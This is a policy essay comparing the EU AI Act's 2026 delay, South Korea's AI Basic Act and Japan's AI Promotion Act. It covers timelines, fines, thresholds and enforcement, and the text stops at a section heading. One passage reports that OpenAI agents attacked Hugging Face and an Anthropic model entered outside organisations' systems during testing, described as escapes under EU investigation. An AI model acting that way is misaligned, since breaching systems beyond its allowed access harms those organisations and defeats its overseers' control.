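The AI Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk systems, but their providers must manage the risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit and policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. For chatbots and image generators, the main duty is to disclose that people are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Providers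 of most other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act.

The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is capable enough that its provider must meet extra safety duties.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
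| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Openness about chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
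| Bans on AI for nudification and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### The abandoned liability law

The Commission first retreated on the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 but which never became law. The directive was meant to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A claimant usually has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. The directive would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a provider had broken a relevant duty, such as one in the AI Act, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output unless the provider disproved it.

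The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025, the same day JD Vance, in Paris, attacked European regulation. It said it foresaw no agreement. This was plausible, since neither the Parliament nor the member states had adopted a position in more than two years, but Axel Voss, the German MEP leading work on the proposal, wanted to continue.

The EU had meanwhile revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, and member states must apply the new version from 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, so it could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software but not an applicant rejected by biased software.

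### "Stop the clock"

The EU had already delayed companies' sustainability reporting duties, which set a precedent for postponing the AI Act. In mid-2025 the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Polish government had drafted proposals that might apply the same "stop the clock" method to the AI Act. On 1 July a group of technology executives, founders and investors asked for a pause until the law was clearer. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), they cited Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson's warning that Europe could fall behind.

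The best-known appeal came two days later from the EU AI Champions Initiative, the business group launched at the Paris summit. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* counted nearly 50 chief executives among the signatories. The initiative's website now lists 58 names, six of them representing trade associations or the initiative itself. The rest come from large companies such as Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, and from many start-ups. Most of the companies use AI rather than build general-purpose models. Mistral, which builds them, also signed, but no American AI developer is on the list. Other signatories include Personio, which sells HR software, and Philips, which makes medical devices.

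The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and on the duties for general-purpose models, which were less than a month away. They wanted the delay to let companies prepare reasonably and to allow "further simplification of the new rules" before anyone had to follow them. They wrote that AI must be subject to regulation, and they did not ask for repeal.

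The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there would be no stopping of the clock, no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The refusal was less final than it sounded. Regnier was referring to deadlines already in the law, which the Commission could not change alone, and Agence Europe described the Commission as closed to a general postponement only "at this stage". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to seek a pause if standards were not ready, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*.

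The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025, but with a grace period, because the original Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them for another year. On 19 November, four and a half months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties.

### Late standards and the competitiveness argument

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that harmonised standards, which turn general legal requirements into technical instructions, were late. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy. A company that follows the standard can presume it has met the requirement. Without a standard, the company must interpret the law itself and may have to repeat the work when the standard appears.

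National governments were late too. They had until 2 August 2025 to set up their supervisory arrangements, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be the single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The lack of finished standards is a good reason to postpone the high-risk duties, at least until the standards are ready, but a poor reason to pause the rules for general-purpose models. The signatories had complained that the code of practice for those rules was missing, but the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, a week after their letter and three weeks before the duties began. Delaying duties because standards are late also rewards governments for missing their own deadline. The standards are not strictly necessary either, because companies have had to follow the EU's privacy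 law since 2018 without harmonised standards of this kind.

The signatories relied more on competitiveness, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were preventing European industry from adopting AI at the scale global competition required, and that a pause would send investors "a strong signal". They did not estimate how much investment the signal would attract. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) put the possible savings from the entire proposal at €297–433 million, less than 1% of the gap of roughly €51 billion between American and European AI investment in 2023.

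A pause also does little to reduce the total cost of compliance. The law firm White & Case told its clients in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required". Companies mostly gain the chance to do the work once, with the standards available. The competitiveness argument for a pause therefore depends largely on the standards being late. It works better as an argument for simplification, which can lower costs permanently.

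### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus as part of a larger package that would also amend privacy, cybersecurity and data laws. Legislators separated the AI part and hurried it through, because the duties for high-risk AI systems would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over products already covered by EU safety law delayed it, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

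The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the member states approved it in the Council on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

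Legislators accepted the pause but rewrote much of the rest.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, with a final deadline | Fixed dates |
| AI literacy (teaching staff to understand AI) | The Commission and member states would encourage it, and companies would lose their general duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
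| Systems in high-risk areas whose providers judge them low-risk | No public registration | Registration with less information |
| Machinery | Stayed under the AI Act's high-risk rules | Moves to machinery law, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028 |
| Nudification and child abuse material | No new ban | Banned |

The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they are less closely tied to the reason for the delay, which was that the standards were not ready. Under the Commission's version, the duties could have started before December 2027 if the standards had arrived early, but the enacted law does not allow this. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will begin anyway unless the EU amends the law again, and companies will be able to repeat the argument that won them the first delay. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the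 European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) asks the Commission to have its guidance and other measures ready in time to avoid this.

Legislators were right to keep the registration duty. A company that sells hiring software can decide for itself that its software performs only a narrow task and so is not high-risk. Without the duty to register, outsiders could not easily discover this decision, let alone question it.

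### What the EU lightened and what it added

Apart from the new dates, the Omnibus made several duties easier to meet:

- Smaller companies may use simpler documents and quality management systems, and some of this relief now extends to firms that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business.
- An AI feature that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property.
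- Where product law already protects people equally well, the Commission may switch off the matching duties in the AI Act.
- Providers may process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to find and correct bias in more kinds of AI system, if this is strictly necessary.

The last of these could help the people the Act protects as well as the companies, because a provider that doesn't know applicants' ethnicity may struggle to tell whether its software discriminates by ethnicity.

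The new bans cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designs a system for either purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. The ban on use applies only to people who set out to make the material.

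The EU also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission had estimated that the extra work would need 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could move from other jobs.

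The Omnibus did not weaken the earlier bans or the duties on general-purpose models. It also kept the main requirements for high-risk systems but gave companies more time to meet them. The law is therefore mostly a pause with some simplification, and its new bans make the rules stricter in one area than the original Act.

### Hiring software and medical devices

Suppose a company in Milan launches a program in March 2027 that ranks job applications. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties applied from 2 August 2026, so before launch the company would have had to examine its training data for bias, document how the program works and make sure that recruiters could overrule its rankings. The new date is 2 December 2027, which gives makers of such software 16 more months. Italian equality law still forbids discrimination in the meantime, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect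 it and find evidence.

The Milan company may gain more than 16 months, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. The original Act had this exemption too, but the later date lets products released in the extra 16 months qualify. The company could keep selling its March 2027 version to new customers after the deadline without meeting the duties. Software companies tend to update their products often, though, so the exemption may not last long.

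A company that makes software for finding tumours in medical scans has 12 more months to comply, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Patients are better protected during the delay than job applicants, because medical device law already requires an outside body to examine many such products. The AI Act would add checks for problems particular to AI. For example, software trained on data with few scans of dark skin or of young women might miss more tumours in these patients.

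The exemption could matter more for medical devices, because manufacturers often sell the same device for years. The regulation's preamble confirms that once a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit before August 2028, it can keep selling identical ones under the exemption. That gives it a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving the design. However, providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a rule that may cover some devices sold to public hospitals.

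For products exempted by the later cut-off date, the pause comes close to repeal. This is a stronger objection to the Omnibus than the delay itself. Legislators could have postponed the duties while keeping the original cut-off date for exemptions.

### Objections and replies

Civil society groups opposed the pause from the start. On 9 July 2025, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission, according to EDRi's *Open letter* (2025). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued that the Commission should implement and enforce its laws instead of "unraveling" them. The letter itself, published as the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), presents the signatories as defenders of fundamental rights, consumers and responsible innovation. A pause saves companies money and leaves the risk with the people their systems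 assess for jobs, loans or benefits.

Supporters of the pause can fairly argue that rules would protect few people in 2026 if companies don't know how to follow them and no authority is ready to enforce them. But that is no reason for products launched during the pause to escape the duties after it ends.

Critics could also object that the Commission prepared the law without a full impact assessment. It did publish cost estimates and consult widely, receiving 513 responses to its last call for evidence on the digital package. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare, but the Parliament and the member states then chose different options on the start dates, AI literacy, registration and machinery. Lack of time was the better defence, since a full assessment might have delayed the bill beyond August 2026.

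Companies that had asked for a two-year pause also had a grievance, because they got 16 months at most and no pause on general-purpose models. Firms that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to, and some of their slower competitors may now never have to spend it. The Commission can answer that these firms are at least ready, but companies will have less reason to believe the next deadline it sets.

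### The rules for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties are the closest EU equivalent to the frontier law that Labour promised in Britain. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

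Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice or by other means. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, fine companies and take models off the market. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people a week before these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

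That unit had an urgent case almost immediately. OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, an MEP who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, Yicai reported. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

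The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies must answer formal requests, and the Commission can eventually fine those that don't.

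On 11 September Regnier, who had refused a pause 14 months earlier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall models, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

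### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

Lawyers quoted in coverage of the case dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. A company can argue that the EU meant to regulate products, not laboratories. The exemption was already causing confusion in 2025, when the Commission promised guidance on how it applies, mainly in response to questions about medical research.

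The Commission could argue that the Act covers some work before release, because it requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks arising from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. If a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, the Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply. The first argument would matter more, because it would give the EU some authority over what companies do inside their laboratories, an area where MPs on Britain's business committee found one of the largest gaps in British law.

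Even if the Commission wins this argument, it will have trouble judging what the companies tell it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public classification of these choices, so that the AI Office could compare companies without dictating their methods. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would give officials better access to the evidence, but they would still need a common standard for judging it.

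By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines or formal cases under these rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to support full enforcement. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

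## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its deferred fines

South Korea has softened its AI Basic Act without postponing the duties in it, which have been in force since 22 January 2026. The Act leaves many definitions to an enforcement decree, which the government writes, and lets the Ministry of Science and ICT decide when to investigate and whom to fine. The government could therefore narrow the law's reach and delay its penalties without a vote in the National Assembly, whereas the EU had to pass a new law to postpone its high-risk duties.

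### What the Act requires

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the Act in December 2024, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Growth was one of its aims from the start, as the first article names both protecting human rights and strengthening national competitiveness in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Act places duties on companies for three kinds of AI.

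| Kind of AI | Main duties | What the ministry said it covered in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Tell users in advance that a service uses AI, and label what it produces | Commercial services, with some exceptions |
| High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge, keep records | No service in South Korea |
| The largest models | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life | No model in the world |

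The strictest labelling rule requires that people be able to recognise realistic images, video and sound as made by AI. For other output, the decree also allows labels that only machines can read, as long as the company tells users at least once that AI made it. Companies need no label where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

The Act's high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk category. It covers ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, transport and the grading of pupils. An AI system in one of these areas is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its provider must publish the main points of its risk plan and keep its records for five years. Companies must also make an effort to assess the system's effect on people's rights, a weaker requirement than a duty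 to assess it.

### A threshold that no model met

The safety duties for the largest models apply only if a system was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, uses the most advanced technology, and threatens serious harm to basic rights (윤, 2026, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*). The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. It is a total for the whole of training, although several English accounts give it as a rate per second.

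In September 2025 the government said that no model anywhere had reached the 10^26 computing threshold but that it expected some to do so soon, according to Asia Business Daily. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the ministry said at a press briefing in January 2026 that still no model met all three tests. No newer official count appears to be public. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so some may now meet the computing test, but the ministry could still find that they fail one of the other two.

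Officials called these duties a world first, although the EU's equivalent duties had applied since August 2025.

The threshold also excludes South Korea's own developers for now. The government planned to distribute 10,000 advanced chips among companies, researchers and national projects from February 2026, according to Digital Today. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, all 10,000 together would need 2 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly eight months, to reach 10^26 operations on a single model. Companies also have their own chips, and newer chips are faster, but the first developers to cross the threshold will probably be American. The competitiveness argument against this part of the Act is therefore weak, because it places almost no burden on domestic firms.

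### Fines, orders and the grace period

The Act caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. According to the law firm Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying an order to correct a violation, or refusing an inspection. Cooley does not list a missing label on a video, which fits the ministry's account in Jie's report that officials first order a company to correct the problem and fine it only if it ignores the order.

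Even without a grace period, the fine would be a weak deterrent. If the ministry caught one in 20 violators and fined those it caught the maximum, the average violator would pay 1.5 million won, about $1,000. Designing and testing the labels could easily cost more. The ministry's power to suspend a dangerous service is a much greater threat to a large company, but it depends on an investigation.

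The Ministry of Science and ICT proposed a grace period in September 2025. Its aim was an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted in Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025). In November it settled on at least one year without fines, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By the time the Act took effect, the ministry had extended the grace period to most investigations. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

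Deferring investigations softens the law more than deferring fines does. Even without a fine, the ministry can use an investigation to establish what a company did, and then order a correction or warn other companies. A company that ignores the Act may never hear from the ministry if there is no investigation.

Some delay was justified. The day before the Act took effect, Yoo (2026) reported in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* that the government had not released key decrees and guidelines in advance. Fining companies for misreading rules they had barely seen would have been unfair. One member of the National Assembly had proposed postponing the law until January 2029, and the grace period at least put companies under a legal duty three years earlier. But the late guidelines only justify deferring fines, and don't explain why officials should also stop investigating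 all but the worst cases.

### Who falls outside the definitions

The Act allows the government to add to the ten areas on the high-impact list, but it added none and read the existing ones narrowly. Jie's report describes high-impact AI as fully automated systems, with no human intervention in their decisions, and mentions self-driving cars as a possible future example. The definition in CSET's translation does not require full automation. Not all lawyers base their advice to clients on the narrower reading. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column for companies, 이광욱 (2026) recommends a closer check wherever AI makes or strongly influences a decision about someone's job, loan or treatment.

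The Act names hiring as a high-impact area, but on the ministry's reading, a program that ranks job applicants could fall outside that category if a recruiter makes the final choice. If the program rejected people by itself, its provider would have duties, but the employer using it probably would not. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*, reports that the government treats hospitals, employers and banks that use AI in their decisions as mere "users", who need not explain anything to the people affected. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination therefore cannot rely on the Act to get an explanation from the employer.

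The decree narrows the duties further for companies that offer AI services. If a system's developer has met its duties, a company that builds a service on the system does not have to repeat them. Measures taken under a similar law, such as the one on digital medical products, also count. This makes sense when a second check would only repeat the first, but less so when the danger comes from how the company uses the system, which the developer may not know.

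Civil society groups think the Act barely regulates AI. In Sangeun Lee's article, they cite the robotic patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel introduced at a plant in 2025. Critics saw the dogs as a way to monitor workers, but the government's guidelines generally exclude surveillance that poses no direct physical danger. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, objected that the Act, unlike the EU's, bans nothing. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vague wording would leave gaps.

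Other Korean laws fill some of these gaps. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a review for the Stimson Center in Washington, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) notes that people who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them can go to prison, and that election law bans deepfakes in the last 90 days of a campaign. Min expects the country's privacy law, which an experienced regulator enforces, to provide most of the real oversight of AI. The privacy law would help an applicant whose data a company misused, but it would not require anyone to test a frontier model.

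### The price of one unlabelled video

South Korea can fine a company at most 30 million won if its service produces a realistic AI video without a label, and only after the company ignores an order. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for breaking the labelling rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Seungmin Helen Lee compares the South Korean fine with €35 million, but that is the EU's maximum for banned uses of AI.

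| Company's yearly turnover | Maximum in South Korea | Maximum in the EU | EU maximum as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €17,000 | €30,000 | About 2 |
| €400 million | €17,000 | €15 million | About 870 |
| €50 billion | €17,000 | €1.5 billion | About 87,000 |

These are maximum fines, and a European authority would be unlikely to impose anything close to them for a single video. Under the Korean law, a fine of €17,000 could deter a start-up but would hardly affect a global developer. The flat cap therefore puts the most pressure on the small domestic firms that the government most wants to spare.

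Korean companies that sell in Europe face the EU's maximum fines anyway. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that when the EU's labelling duties began to apply in August 2026, people in the Korean industry expected little extra work at home because the Basic Act already required something similar. The Act may have prepared exporters for a stricter law even with its own fines deferred.

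### A place among the top three AI powers

When the government announced the draft decree in November 2025, it said it had focused on promotion over regulation. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon called the decree a cornerstone of South Korea's position among "the world's top three AI powers". In practice this means third place, because the country is not expected to overtake the United States or China.

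The national plan for 2026–2028, the 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), also reflects that aim. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, home-grown models, defence and "AI regulatory innovation". None has safety in its title, though several could include safety measures.

South Korea has a better claim to third place in AI than most of its rivals. It came third on Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, though far behind the United States and China. The government supports companies building Korean models to reduce dependence on foreign ones, and drops the weaker teams after assessments every six months. By August 2026, Epoch AI had listed models from all four remaining teams as notable, according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026).

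This gives the competitiveness argument more force in South Korea than in Canada or Britain. Strict regulation of AI models may one day burden companies that the Korean government funds. For now, though, only the labelling and high-impact rules can cost Korean firms money, and labelling is the easiest duty for companies to meet.

Min saw the renaming of South Korea's national AI committee as another sign that the government's priorities had shifted from oversight to growth. The original Act created a National Artificial Intelligence Committee (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). The government renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee, and the amended Act of January 2026 calls it the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The name alone is weak evidence, because the committee was always meant to steer national policy rather than police companies. The contents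 of the amended Act are more informative. It adds articles on research institutes and on help with the cost of buying AI, and it keeps all the articles on companies' duties (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

### What companies asked in the first year

Companies had sent 461 online enquiries to the ministry's support desk by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 high-impact AI, together 71% of the total.

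The machine-readable label was a common problem. A company may use an invisible watermark to avoid spoiling an image, but must then tell users in text or speech that AI made it. Critics said this requirement removed most of the benefit of making the watermark invisible. A lawyer told 조 that developers of AI models should add the watermark because they have the technical means, which many companies that build services on those models lack.

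The definition of high-impact AI is unclear because it relies on the words "significant impact". Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people could reasonably disagree about what the words cover, and that a binding law or decree should define them instead of a ministry notice. Companies must decide for themselves before launch whether their product qualifies as high-impact. They can ask the ministry, which usually has 30 days to answer and can take 30 more.

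In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, conducted before the Act took effect, 98% of 101 start-ups said they were not ready to comply. They had not yet seen the final guidelines, so the figure is a better measure of their confusion at the time than of how difficult the duties are. Still, the Act applies to firms of every size, and a ten-person firm rarely employs a lawyer. The American think tank ITIF argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the law's definitions cover ordinary tools, and that it requires companies to report on their procedures but does not judge how their systems perform.

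The start-ups and civil society groups are partly describing the same defect, the law's vague wording, which leads cautious firms to do too much and gives careless ones an excuse to do nothing. The grace period has made this harder to fix because the ministry clarifies the law partly by applying it to real cases, and it has deferred most of those. The support desk can advise a company about its own product, but that advice is a poor substitute for published decisions.

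Larger companies have been happier. In October 2026 Amazon Web Services praised South Korea's choice to spend the first year on guidance instead of punishment as an example for other countries, according to 심 (2026) in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. A month later the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that guidance had still not settled which company owed which duty, and that people harmed when an AI system acts on its own had no adequate way to establish who was responsible, according to 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

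### Growth amendments and stricter bills

Lawmakers changed the Act twice during its first year, both times to promote AI. The National Assembly passed the first set of amendments in December 2025, and the parts that needed a decree took effect on 21 July 2026. These amendments direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying. They also support people with poor access to AI, a group that under the draft decree includes jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that the second amendment, in October, requires projects that create training data with state money to share it through a central platform, the AI Hub.

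The bills that had not yet passed were more mixed. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine in the six weeks to early August. One would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Others would tighten the law:

- The state could designate and manage AI models that endanger national security or public safety.
- Companies would have to limit in advance what their AI agents may do.
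- AI that assigns or manages workers would count as high-impact.

Opposition and government members both proposed stricter rules, so the turn towards growth was not a consensus of the whole Assembly.

On 6 November 2026 the strategy committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation. Lawmakers had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous Assembly (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under the principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said this would make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

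Under the principles, the government may write a separate law where speed matters for competitiveness, as with data centres, but to protect people from misuse it will legislate quickly once a danger to life, safety or basic rights has become real and existing law cannot deal with it. Waiting for a danger to become real is reasonable for harms that start small, such as a new kind of fraud, but much less so for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The committee seems to have seen part of this problem, because at the same meeting it set up a task force on superintelligence to propose ten additions to the national plan by June 2027.

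### Whether fines will start in January 2027

Fines could begin on 22 January 2027, a year after the Act took effect, but they don't have to. The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year and said in January 2026 that it might be extended, depending on international standards and market conditions. In July, Seungmin Helen Lee wrote that an extension was still possible and urged the government to phase in enforcement with higher penalties instead. The ministry does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

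The ministry can cite its two conditions to justify waiting. Now that the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, Korean companies can argue they should not face penalties before European ones do. This argument does not work for labelling, because the EU's duties there already apply. The ministry could therefore end the grace period for labels first and extend it for high-impact AI, where companies still do not know what the law covers.

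Even if the whole grace period ends on time, few fines are likely to follow immediately. Officials would first have to investigate, and for most violations they could fine a company only after it ignored an order to correct the problem.

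## Japan's AI Promotion Act

Unlike South Korea, which deferred the fines in its AI law, Japan passed a law with no fines. Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in effect by 1 September. A year earlier, Japan had seemed to be preparing binding rules for the developers of the largest models. The government never put those rules into a bill, and observers disagree about whether Japan reversed course or continued its long preference for voluntary guidance.

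### What Japan considered in 2024

In February 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a concept paper for a law on AI, and in May the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team published a white paper. Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the think tank CSIS, writes in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that both papers recommended new regulations for large foundation models.

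The party's paper was more specific. The government would have designated developers of models above a certain size, and required these developers to test their models for dangers, protect them against theft, tell users about their limits and report on their own compliance. It could also have ordered corrections and imposed penalties. In scope, the plan was closer to the frontier law that Labour promised in Britain than to the EU's AI Act.

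Neither document committed the government to a bill. In July 2024 the Cabinet Office formed a study group to work out the next steps, according to *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, by the law firm White & Case. Other 2024 documents pointed towards promotion and voluntary rules. In April two ministries had published their voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. The government's ambition to make Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country" comes from a white paper published that year, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the American privacy think tank FPF.

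The study group published its interim report on 4 February 2025, a week before JD Vance's speech in Paris. The group rejected rules only for large foundation models and said that any future regulation should depend on actual risk, not a model's size. For the time being, it preferred existing laws for each sector and voluntary measures by companies. Size is a crude measure of danger, as South Korea found when it set a threshold that no model met. But nobody can judge the actual risk of a new frontier model without testing it, which the party's 2024 plan would have required developers to do.

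### What the Act asks of companies

The Act's main aim is growth. Its principles, in the official English version (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025), include keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan and making the country's AI industry more competitive internationally. The Act acknowledges that AI can facilitate crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency to address these risks. It does not mention discrimination or loss of control.

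The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which drafts a national AI plan and coordinates the ministries. The prime minister chairs it, and every cabinet minister is a member.

Only one of the 28 articles sets out what companies that use AI must do. Under it, they should use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the government's measures. Citizens should also take an interest in AI, according to the Act. FPF describes the duty to cooperate as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts. *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers, 2026) notes that the wording on cooperation is stronger than the wording on using AI, and the text supports this reading. The difference is small in practice because companies face no penalty for breaking either duty.

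The government's power to investigate is also limited. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and to give companies guidance and advice based on what it finds. But the Act gives officials no power to search an office or compel a company to hand over documents.

The Act also does not mention publicly naming companies. Japanese news reports said that the government might name them in serious cases, and FPF thought it would probably have the authority. The most likely legal basis is a phrase in Article 16 that allows "other necessary measures".

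The law covers foreign companies, at least in principle. According to One Asia Lawyers, the minister responsible told parliament in April 2025 that it would apply to those doing business with people in Japan, for example by offering AI services in Japanese.

### How a law without fines is meant to work

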